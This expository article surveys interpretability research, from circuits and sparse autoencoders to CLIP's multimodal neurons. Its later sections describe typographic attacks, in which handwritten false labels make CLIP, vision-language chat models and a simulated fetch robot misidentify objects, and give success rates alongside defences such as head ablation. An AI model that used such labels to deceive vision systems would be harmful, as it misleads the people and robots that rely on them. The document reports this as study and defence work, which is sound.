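# Abstract concept features in neural networks, from CLIP's multimodal neurons to multilingual language models

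## What the circuits program hoped to find, and how an abstract feature is tested

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through many layers of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Some of them respond to one subject across very different forms. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described single neurons of this kind in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported comparable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. Both teams worked within the circuits program, which tries to explain networks through their internal features and the connections between them. Chris Olah began work of this kind in 2018, and he and his colleagues published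 a description of the program in 2020.

### Neurons, directions and features

A neuron in such a network multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation. In an example from Feucht and Bau's *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), the previous layer's activations are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The function is ReLU, which leaves a positive sum alone and replaces a negative one with zero, so the activation is also 0.666. Researchers say a neuron "fires" when its activation is high.

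A direction is a weighted mix of the neurons in one layer. The second neuron in the same example has an activation of 1.57, so a direction made of half the first neuron and half the second has a value of about 1.12 on this input. A single neuron is a direction with all the weight on that neuron. Directions matter because a network may store a property in a mix of neurons rather than in any single one. The usual example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result at or near the list for "queen".

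A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, and researchers usually take it to be a neuron or a direction. However, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the term hard to define satisfactorily and considered three working definitions without committing to one.

### Three claims and two hopes

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sets out the circuits program in three deliberately speculative claims. The first is "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions." The second is "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits." The paper adds that people can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits. The third claim, which it calls universality, is "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The paper compares these claims with three that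 Theodor Schwann made about living cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

Olah and colleagues drew most of their evidence from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Its early layers contain neurons that fire for a curved edge at one orientation, and they gave seven arguments that these neurons are curve detectors. Images optimised to make such a neuron fire show curves. The photographs that activate it most contain curves, and artificial curves activate it as expected. As a photograph rotates, one detector stops firing and the detector for the next orientation starts. The neuron's incoming weights amount to a procedure for finding curves, and the later neurons that use its output respond to shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, a set of weights written by hand to follow the same procedure largely reproduces the original neuron.

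A deeper circuit shows how a network can build an abstraction. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two pathways that inhibit each other, then combines the pathways in neurons that fire for a head facing either way. The network could have used a cruder method and detected eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

The evidence for the third claim, universality, was weaker. Curve detectors and one other low-level type of neuron appeared in several vision networks of different design. Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal" and said that circuits research could continue even if universality proved false.

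These claims can support two different hopes, which *Zoom In* does not separate. The weak hope is that people can understand many of a network's features, given enough work. The strong hope is that networks divide the world as people do, so that their features would closely resemble a list of human concepts. The first claim requires only the weak hope to be true, and one of the essay's examples shows how the two hopes differ. High-low frequency detectors fire where a finely patterned region borders a smooth one, which helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. They are simple once explained, but the researchers had not anticipated them, and everyday language has no word for what they detect.

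Universality is closer to the strong hope but falls short of it, because networks trained on similar photographs could learn the same features as one another without sharing them with people. Olah and colleagues speculated that brains might share some of the features, and thought the best evidence would be a feature found first in a network and only later in an animal.

### Concept cells in the human brain

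Neuroscientists had already found cells in the human brain that seemed to respond to the same person across different pictures. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) describes recordings from eight patients with drug-resistant epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted depth electrodes to locate the source of the seizures, and fine wires on the electrodes picked up the firing of nearby cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, the team showed three to eight variants of each picture that had made any cell respond. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time.

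The team recorded from 993 units. A unit is either one cell or a few cells whose signals cannot be separated in the wire's recording, and 650 of the units were groups of cells. Of the 993, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object.

One unit fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and for none of the other 80 pictures. The others included photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, so even this famous case is not perfectly invariant. A unit in another patient fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry". It did not fire for other images of Catwoman. A face and a string of letters share no visual features that could explain why the unit fired for both.

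Responses to names were rare, however. The team tested names in 18 of its 21 sessions, and only eight of the 132 responsive units fired for both a person or object and its written name. The share was higher in a later paper, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, where 86 of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching name. The researchers call only those 86 "concept cells." The responses also seem to stay the same when the context changes. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, 97% of the neurons that responded to a person or place did not change their response between two stories while patients were learning them, and none changed during recall.

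Quian Quiroga and colleagues argued that these units were not "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each stand for one subject, such as one's grandmother, and nothing else. Some units responded to more than one person or object, and a half-hour session could cover only a tiny part of what a patient might recognise. The researchers also found responsive units too easily for the grandmother-cell account to be right. If each cell fired for only one of the many thousands of subjects that a person knows, a set of a hundred pictures would hardly ever contain the right one. A later paper by Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008) is titled *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*, where "sparse" means that each cell responds to only a small fraction of things.

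Researchers now dispute whether the cells follow concepts at all. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe a rival proposal that some of the cells are "feature neurons", which respond to things that look alike. They object that the study behind it showed each picture only once, used a lax threshold for a response and measured delays too long for visual perception. Quian Quiroga is defending his own discovery, and Feucht and Bau report that Gabriel Kreiman, a co-author of the 2005 paper, has come to doubt this line of work. The review's main example is a cell that fired for the actor Mr. T, both in photographs and by name. It also fired for Dolph Lundgren but not for Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in *Rocky* films. Arruda and Quian Quiroga attribute this to a link formed by the patient's experience. If they are right,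 the cell matches neither the concept of one man nor a category that other people would recognise.

### From polysemantic neurons to sparse autoencoders

Many artificial neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues found no underlying similarity between these, since images optimised to excite the neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read because a single weight stands for 25 possible connections when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five.

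The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemantic neurons, which are an observation, from superposition, which is a hypothesis about their cause. A layer of *n* neurons can have only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction if it tolerates some interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference does little harm when features are rarely active together.

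Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a very small network trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored additional ones in overlapping directions. The researchers could not say how much of this applies to large networks.

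If superposition is common, the neuron is the wrong unit to study and researchers have to find the directions themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network for this purpose. It rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few active features from a large set, its dictionary. Call the activations at one point in the model **x**. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder computes how active each feature *i* is:

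$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The decoder multiplies each feature's direction **d**ᵢ by that activation and adds up the results, together with a constant **c**:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to lower the average, over many activations, of this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

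The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises heavy use of features. The second term includes the length of **d**ᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by pairing small activations with long directions. Researchers choose λ and the dictionary size, so the features that emerge depend partly on those choices and not only on the model under study.

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's state at one point, but not the computation that leads from one state to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to describe that computation (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Most current language models are transformers, which carry a running list of numbers, the residual stream, from layer to layer. Blocks of neurons called MLPs read this stream and add their outputs to it. A CLT imitates the MLPs. Each of its features reads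 the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Training again rewards accuracy and few active features.

Researchers can then replace the MLPs with these features and trace the features' influence on one another and on the output for a given prompt. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph. In an 18-layer test model, the substitute with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the substitute may also use different mechanisms, so they test their graphs with interventions, changing activations along a feature's direction and comparing the effects with what the graph predicts.

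### Four tests for an abstract feature

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in a model that handles text and images, and labels it "coffee". The label could be right in one respect and wrong in another, so the researcher needs four tests to check it.

*Invariance* means that the feature responds to the concept in every form. A coffee feature should respond to a photograph of an espresso, a sketch of a steaming cup, the English word and the Finnish word *kahvi*. A feature that responds only to the English spelling is selective but not invariant. The 228 units in the sleep study that responded to one picture but not to its name showed selectivity without this kind of invariance. Researchers never test every form, so a claim of invariance applies only to the forms they tested.

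*Specificity* means that the feature fires for little besides its concept. If the coffee feature responds to coffee in every form but also to tea and cocoa, it is invariant but not specific. The same feature might meet both criteria if it were labelled "hot drinks". To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text on which a feature fires matches the feature's label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The score does not account for mentions of coffee that the feature misses, because it covers only text on which the feature is active.

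*Causal use* means that the model relies on the feature. The coffee feature might fire at every mention of coffee without any later step using it. Researchers test for causal use by changing the feature's activity and measuring the effect. Feucht and Bau describe a scene-classification network in which removing one "snow" neuron cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. Turning a feature up shows that it can produce an effect, but not whether the model normally depends on it. The effect may also vary with context. In an image-generating network, activating "door" neurons added doors in plausible places but not in the sky. Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded their patients' cells without altering the firing, so their results are not evidence for or against causal use.

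*Human correspondence* means that people use the same categories as the network. A feature might fire for every drink made by stirring powder into hot water, including instant coffee, cocoa and packet soup but not espresso. It could respond to all of these in words and pictures, respond to nothing else, and help the model predict the word "stir". Anyone could understand this feature, which is all the weak hope requires. But few people sort drinks this way, and a network made up mostly of such features would count against the strong hope. Feucht and Bau raise the similar possibility that a small language model has one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for acronyms, Python constants and shouting on the internet.

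The fourth test needs evidence from people, whose concepts can differ. One of the epilepsy patients mistook photographs of the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House. A unit in that patient's hippocampus fired for both buildings and for the written words "Sydney Opera". Visual similarity might explain the response to the photographs, but it cannot explain the response to the words. The unit matched the patient's own mistaken concept of the Opera House, so it would not have matched the concept of anyone who could tell the two buildings apart.

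## CLIP's multimodal neurons and the attacks that exploited them

The artificial neurons most like the Opera House unit are those that Goh and colleagues reported in CLIP in March 2021. They fire for a subject in photographs, drawings and pictures of its written name. CLIP learned to read during training and has no separate component for reading.

### Training on images and captions

CLIP has a vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the web, as Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) describe in *Not What You Asked For*.

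Each training step takes a batch of *N* pairs and compares every image with every caption. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If **u**ᵢ is the list for image *i* and **v**ⱼ is the list for caption *j*, their similarity is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j}{\|\mathbf{u}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{v}_j\|}$$

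and the loss for image *i* is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The number τ sets how sharply the loss favours the best match. The loss is low only when the image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Training lowers both this loss and the corresponding loss for matching a caption to its image. Researchers call an objective of this kind contrastive.

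The finished model can sort images into categories that its designers never specified, which is called zero-shot classification. A user encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each category, and the answer is the phrase whose list of numbers is most similar to the image's.

Contrastive training rewards an encoder for using anything in an image that helps match it to its caption. For example, if the caption of a street photograph repeats the name on a shop sign, being able to read the sign helps the encoder match the two.

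In this work, a neuron that "responds to text" is a neuron in the vision encoder that fires when an image contains writing, which the encoder receives as pixels. Training directly requires CLIP to represent a photograph of a spider and the typed caption "a spider" similarly, so Goh and colleagues thought that match less interesting than one between the photograph and a picture of the word "spider". The training objective doesn't directly compare those two images.

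### How the team examined a neuron

Goh and colleagues studied four CLIP models whose vision encoders are ResNets, networks that consist mostly of convolutional layers. They concentrated on the last convolutional layer of a mid-sized model called RN50-x4. Models of every size had multimodal neurons. An earlier version that learned to predict captions word by word seems to have had them too, which suggests that the contrastive objective is not essential for these neurons to form.

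The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to search a large dataset for the images that activate it most. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the first example, the Spider-Man neuron, this way. The team also turned English words into images and recorded which ones activated each neuron most strongly.

Feature visualization creates an image instead of searching for one. A program adjusts the pixels until the neuron's activation is as high as possible. This works badly for a neuron that fires for faces, logos and words alike, because the program tends to jumble them together or to show only one. The team therefore developed faceted feature visualization. They gathered images on one theme, such as faces, and trained a simple classifier on an early layer of the model to tell these from ordinary images. The program then searched for the image *x* that maximises

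$$f(g(x)) + \mathbf{w}^{\top}\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here *g*(*x*) is the list of activations in the early layer, *f* computes the neuron's activation from that list, and **w** holds the classifier's weights. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and ∇*f* measures how each early activation affects the neuron. The second term therefore rewards signs of a face mainly where they also excite the neuron. For emotion neurons, the face theme produces smiles, tears or wide-eyed shock.

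The most careful method measured a neuron before its ReLU step and covered its whole range of activation, including negative values. The team divided this range into equal steps and drew the same number of images from each, which meant checking millions of images to fill the extremes. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The result is the share of images at each level that show, for example, one politician. This measures specificity well but invariance poorly, because most images barely activate any given neuron, and any pictures of a rare subject that the neuron misses are hard to find among the many others.

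### People and places

The Spider-Man neuron fires for photographs of someone in the costume, comics and drawings of the character, and images of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it with the Halle Berry unit from the epilepsy study and with a person-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to writing. The CLIP neuron is more invariant than the InceptionV1 neuron, but it is not very specific, because it also fires for real spiders and other characters from the Spider-Man films.

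CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of neurons, often for related subjects, rather than with a dedicated neuron. The team found no Jennifer Aniston neuron, although a neuron for the television series *Friends* fires for her. Donald Trump was the only person with a dedicated neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They suggested that whether a person has a dedicated neuron depends partly on how often that person appears in the training data, which OpenAI collected in 2019, and partly on how strongly the public reacts to them.

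The researchers sorted about 650 images that activated the Trump neuron to different degrees. Activations have no natural unit, so they measured them in standard deviations from zero. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images related to Trump, including caricatures, effigies and campaign hats. The neuron fired more weakly for close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Its activation was negative for rainbow flags and for Martin Luther King Jr. Only four of the sorted images fell into this last group, so the team also tested the top ten results of image searches for "black rights" and "gay rights", which gave activations of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations.

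They also compared photographs of eleven public figures speaking at a microphone. The neuron seemed to respond more strongly to people more closely associated with Trump. They described a person neuron as a landscape of associations, with the person at its highest peak. The comparison relies on intuition, since nobody measured how closely the public associates these people with one another.

Region neurons respond to the names, buildings, clothing, wildlife and well-known people of one part of the world. Many also fire for the right area of an unlabelled world map. To estimate how common they are, the team looked at the five words that activated each neuron most. All five were geographical for 64 neurons in RN50-x4, or 2.5% of the layer. Including neurons that respond to words associated with a region, such as "hockey" for Canada, they put the share at about 4%, and at up to 8% on a looser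 definition. The regions range from the northern hemisphere to the west coast of the United States. Every model had an Australia neuron, but some had no neuron for the United Kingdom and seemed to cover it with one for Europe.

One region neuron shows that the strongest activations can mislead. Goh and colleagues sorted more than 400 images for what they called the East Africa neuron. At the highest activation levels, it fired for flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium levels, which are far more common, it responded mostly to people's ethnicity, so a researcher who looked only at the top images would have missed most of what the neuron does. The label is also doubtful, because the word that activated the neuron most was "Ghana", a country in West Africa. The team acknowledged that they lacked the cultural knowledge to tell the model's three Africa neurons apart properly.

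### Emotions and object categories

CLIP also has dozens of neurons for emotions. The one for happiness responds to smiles and to the word "joy", and the one for surprise responds to "OMG!" and to startled faces, even when most of the face is hidden. English has many more emotion words than CLIP has emotion neurons, so the team asked how the model represents the others. They looked at the point where the two encoders meet. If **x** is the list of neuron activations for an image and **t** is the text encoder's list for a caption, the score for the pair is approximately

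$$\frac{\mathbf{x}^{\top} W \mathbf{t}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{t}\|}$$

where *W* is a fixed table of weights. For any one caption, *W***t** gives a weight to every image neuron. Goh and colleagues computed these weights for sentences about each emotion, such as "I am feeling bored". They then used a statistical method that keeps as few neurons as possible to find the ones that best separate each emotion from the rest. Bored came out as relaxed plus grumpy, jealous as success plus grumpy, and intimate as a soft smile plus a heart minus sickness.

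These sums simplify the calculation inside the model. The formula leaves out part of how the vision encoder combines different areas of an image, and the researchers removed some neurons by hand because they responded to fragments of text. To check the sums, they raised the activation of the top neuron in each one while the model processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. This is some evidence that the model uses these neurons to score emotion words, though a test that only raises activations is limited.

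The team then described all the emotion words as mixtures of a few underlying factors. With two factors, they roughly recovered valence and arousal, the scales of pleasantness and intensity that psychologists use for moods. With seven, they came close to a standard list of basic emotions, except that a group of words about affection replaced disgust. This is the closest the study comes to testing whether CLIP groups emotions as people do, but the test is indirect, because the words came from a psychologist's chart of feelings and the weights depend on a text encoder trained on captions people wrote. The agreement may therefore reflect how people write about emotions rather than how the vision encoder groups faces.

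Object categories gave a similar result. The team built a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, that used only three neurons per category on average. The right answer was among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, which is low for a modern classifier but high for so few neurons. Many of the neurons grouped categories in conventional ways. One gave evidence for bald eagles, magpies and other birds, and another for violins, banjos and other string instruments. A less conventional group contained categories related to water. CLIP had never been given ImageNet's hierarchy of categories, and Goh and colleagues suggested that such hierarchies may be universal in learning systems. Their evidence for this is thin, since every model they studied had learned from captions in a language that already has words such as "bird" and "dog".

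### What the neurons missed and mixed up

These neurons are selected examples, so the team also classified a sample of 50 neurons from the same layer to estimate how typical they are. They judged 76% to be interpretable and 18% to be polysemantic but with recognisable parts, and could not explain the remaining 6%. Because the sample is small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. The figure is more relevant to the weak hope than the strong one, because a neuron can be easy to understand without matching a category that most people use. For example, CLIP has a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012.

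Some of CLIP's polysemantic neurons, unlike InceptionV1's, responded to subjects that seemed to overlap in one superficial respect but otherwise differ. Goh and colleagues called these neurons "conjoined". One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which share their opening letters. Another responded to actors and velociraptors, two words with similar endings. Goh and colleagues thought the overlap might be left over from a stage of training when the model could not yet tell the words apart, but they did not rule out coincidence.

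Spelling also affected which words had similar activations in CLIP. The researchers gave the vision encoder pictures of words and looked for the words with the most similar activations. The nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs", whereas in an ordinary language model's embeddings they were Austria, Belgium and Germany.

CLIP's recognition of words across languages was limited. OpenAI had filtered the training data for English, yet a "positivity" neuron responded to pictures of the words "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and to congratulations in several languages, including the Indonesian "Selamat". The team found no case in which a word in a non-Latin script activated a neuron for its meaning. Chinese or Arabic writing activated the neuron for the corresponding region, so the model could identify the script without understanding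 the words.

Other associations were prejudiced. One neuron responded to pictures of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". Across all the neurons, the activations for "Muslims" were more similar to those for "Terrorist" than were the activations for any other word that did not contain "terror" (a cosine similarity of 0.52, after subtracting the average for 10,000 English words). A neuron for illegal immigration responded to Latin American countries. The neurons weighted for "confident" included one for overweight people, and those for "pressured" included one for Asian culture. These features may closely match associations that some people make online, but a match with human thinking is not always desirable.

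### Topics that came from the captions

Neuroscientists had used the term "concept neurons" for cells like the Halle Berry unit. Goh and colleagues were wary of it because it "might encourage people to overinterpret these artificial neurons". They preferred to think of each neuron as the visual version of a topic feature, which in a language model responds to words that tend to occur together, such as "goal", "referee" and "stadium", without standing for any one of them. The evidence fits this description better. A garden spider is not an instance of Spider-Man, but the two belong to the same topic. The weaker firing for Mike Pence also makes sense if the neuron responds to a topic that centres on Trump, whereas it would be a mistake if the neuron were a detector for Trump himself.

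The team also proposed an explanation for where the topics come from. Language models reliably learn topic features, and training pushes CLIP's text and vision encoders to agree, so either the text encoder must lose its topic features or the vision encoder must learn matching ones. They called the second outcome "inverse grounding". Many researchers hope to ground language models by connecting words to images or other experience, but in CLIP the influence seems to run from language to vision.

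If this is right, CLIP is weaker evidence for the strong hope than its neurons make it seem. The vision encoder may group a costume, a comic and a word together because the people who wrote the captions did so. A network trained on pictures alone might not arrive at the same categories. The contrast with InceptionV1 is consistent with inverse grounding but cannot confirm it, because the two networks differ in size, design and training images. A better test would be to train the same network twice on the same images, once with captions and once without. Goh and colleagues did not do this, and they acknowledged that earlier models might contain multimodal neurons that nobody had found.

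### Writing the wrong word on an object

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. When the team saw that it used writing to classify images, he proposed attacking it with false labels. The team stuck handwritten labels on household objects, and the model often changed its answer to match. They called this a typographic attack and remarked that a six-year-old could carry one out. The attack requires no programming or access to the model.

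To measure the success rate, Chelsea Voss and her colleagues had a program write a word in the same eight places on photographs from ImageNet. Without the added text, a simple classifier that took CLIP's image features as input identified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. An attack succeeded if the classifier's top answer became the intended category, and photographs that already received that answer did not count. In one example, writing "pizza" across a photograph of a chihuahua raised the classifier's probability for pizza to 83.7% and lowered its probability for chihuahua from 17.5% to 1.5%. Each rate in the table comes from 1,000 photographs.

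| Intended category | Text on the image | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The article also mentions a best case of 97%. The team looked for effective labels, so these rates do not show how well an arbitrary one would work. They found some by trying short category names one after another, and found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by studying individual neurons. The neuron for piggy banks, for example, also responded to "price" and "cheap".

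The successful attacks that the researchers devised by starting from a neuron are the study's best evidence that the model uses its multimodal neurons. The word "meow" does not appear in the name "Siamese cat" and looks nothing like the animal. Because the classifier had learned its categories from photographs, the written word could trigger the cat category only if it activated some of the same features as the animal. The researchers predicted this error from studying the neurons, and it occurred. They did not switch the neurons off to see whether the attacks then failed, so other features may have contributed.

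The same result is also evidence that CLIP's concepts do not closely match human ones. A person who sees "pizza" written on a photograph of a dog can read the word and still see a dog. Goh and colleagues compared the attacks with the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and less accurate at naming the colour of a word when it spells a different colour. CLIP had a very high error rate when they tested it on the same task. Unlike people, CLIP cannot slow down to avoid mistakes, because it spends the same time on every image.

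However, the neurons themselves may not be the problem. The activation of a neuron that responds equally to a thing and its name cannot show which is present. The Halle Berry neuron has the same limitation, but there is no reason to think that the patient mistook her written name for the actress. Other cells presumably responded differently to a face and a line of letters. CLIP's ability to tell them apart likewise depends on whether the rest of the network represents the difference.

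### Separating the word from the thing

In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) confirmed that a CLIP model with a transformer vision encoder connects written words with scenes. Without using the text encoder, they had the vision encoder match photographs with pictures of category names. It chose the right name for 15.6% of the photographs in a dataset of 365 kinds of place and 10.6% of those from ImageNet. Both figures are far above chance but well below the 39.5% and 63.4% the model achieves when its text encoder processes typed captions.

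They then tested whether CLIP can recognize written words without relying on their meaning. The model had to match a picture of a string of letters with the correct typed string out of 20,000. It succeeded for 76.4% of real words and 61.8% of random strings, which were almost certainly absent from its training data. CLIP must therefore represent spelling to some extent independently of meaning.

To separate the two, the researchers then trained matrices that keep fewer directions from the 512-dimensional space in which CLIP represents images. In the "learn to spell" version, training pulled together the representations of a picture of a word, the typed word and a photograph with the word on it. In the "forget to spell" version, it pulled together those of a photograph, the same photograph with a word added and the name of the object, and pushed the added word's representation away. Another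 loss term kept the chosen directions close to right angles to each other, so that the matrix selected part of CLIP's space without distorting it.

The two versions had nearly opposite abilities. With 64 dimensions, "learn to spell" matched 91.9% of real words in a held-out set, up from 76.3%, but its accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell to 0.19%. With 256 dimensions, "forget to spell" matched only 1.4% of real words but still classified 50.4% of the photographs correctly. Materzyńska and her co-authors also took 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels. CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4% of them, and "forget to spell" did so in 77.2%.

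Materzyńska and colleagues concluded that their method separates the two abilities cleanly. That is a little too strong, because the separation lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by about six points from 56.7%. Even so, CLIP clearly encodes whether it has seen a word or a thing. The usual comparison with captions adds both kinds of evidence together and loses the distinction. This is compatible with what Goh and colleagues found, since single neurons can respond to both forms while directions across many neurons keep them apart. The two studies are not exactly comparable, because they used vision encoders of different designs and examined slightly different points near the output.

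In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how written words in an image get into the model's final summary of it, using five CLIP models with transformer vision encoders. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers. An additional list, the class token, collects the summary that the model uses to classify the image. Components called attention heads copy information from the patches to the class token.

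The researchers wrote misleading words on photographs and trained a simple classifier at every layer to recover either the object or the word from the class token. Information about the object accumulated gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose steeply in the second half, until the classifier could identify the word more than 99% of the time. To find the heads responsible, they measured how much of each head's attention to the image fell on the patches with writing. Most heads showed no preference, but a few in the later layers strongly favoured text. In the smallest model, the most selective head also reacted to watermarks and copyright notices in ordinary photographs.

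Hufe and colleagues then found that the attacks became less effective when they forced these heads to attend to the class token instead of the patches, and more effective when they increased the heads' attention to the patches. Written words therefore reach the summary largely through a small part of the network. This resembles the two pathways of the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1. In CLIP, one pathway seems to carry an object's appearance and another to carry writing, and they join late. The study did not trace the writing to individual multimodal neurons, so this part remains a conjecture.

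### Attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026

SCAM (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest set of real photographs for testing these attacks. Each of its 1,162 photographs shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. In a second version of each photograph, the researchers covered the writing with the colour of the note. A model has to choose between the object's name and the written word, so guessing would score 50%.

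Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. OpenAI's original models did much worse. One fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, choosing the written word about two times in three. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones. Training data mattered considerably: ten versions of one model that differed only in their data scored between 68% and 92%. The strength of the link between a word and a thing therefore depends partly on the images and captions that developers select.

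Chat models that accept images usually combine a vision encoder with a language model. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) notes that they can be expected to inherit the weakness if the encoder comes from CLIP. Westerhoff and colleagues found that they often do, but that a larger language model helps. LLaVA, an open model that uses one of OpenAI's encoders, scored 58% with a 13-billion-parameter language model and 85% with a 34-billion-parameter one. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 91% and GPT-4o scored 97%. The results do not cover the leading models of 2026. Giving LLaVA an encoder that had done better on SCAM did not clearly improve its robustness.

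Iranmanesh and Liu tested whether false labels could mislead a household robot. In a simulated home, they placed stickers with the name of the object the robot was supposed to fetch. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes, in some of which the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. The robot's memory made the problem worse because false labels stayed on its map of the home after the stickers were out of view. The robot's standard software does not use CLIP and is not vulnerable to the attack. The researchers added CLIP to imitate other robots that use it, so the success rate applies to that design.

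Early defences required training. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes two. PAINT trains the model further on images with false labels, then blends the new weights with the old ones. Defense-Prefix leaves the model unchanged and learns an extra token to put before each category name. Hufe and colleagues instead switched off the heads they had found. Their procedure ranks the heads by their attention to writing, then goes through them in order, cutting each head's link to the class token if doing so makes the model more robust. It stops when accuracy on ordinary photographs has dropped by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row have not helped. It never removed more than about a tenth of the heads, and it raised accuracy on real photographs with false labels by between 9 and 31 points.

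The researchers also tested the defence on a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions. Misleading text lowered that model's accuracy by up to 22 points, and the defence recovered up to 19. They did not test attacks designed to get around the defence, because such tests normally use gradient methods, which an attacker cannot use to adjust a written word. This leaves a gap in the testing, since Goh and colleagues had found effective words by trying many of them.

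In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe another way to find reading heads. They draw thousands of random directions inside each head and measure how much each direction's response depends on the image patches that contain writing. They classify a head as a reading head if it scores well above the others in its layer. The table gives average accuracy for five CLIP models on three sets of photographs with false labels. The averages without a defence are calculated from the results for the individual models.

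| Defence | RTA-100 (1,000 photographs) | Materzyńska and colleagues (180) | PAINT (110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify, as its authors reported it | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% |

Even with the best of these defences, the models still gave the written word as their answer for 11% to 31% of the photographs, depending on the model and the set. Either some information about the writing reaches the summary by other routes, or the chosen heads do not account for all of the reading.

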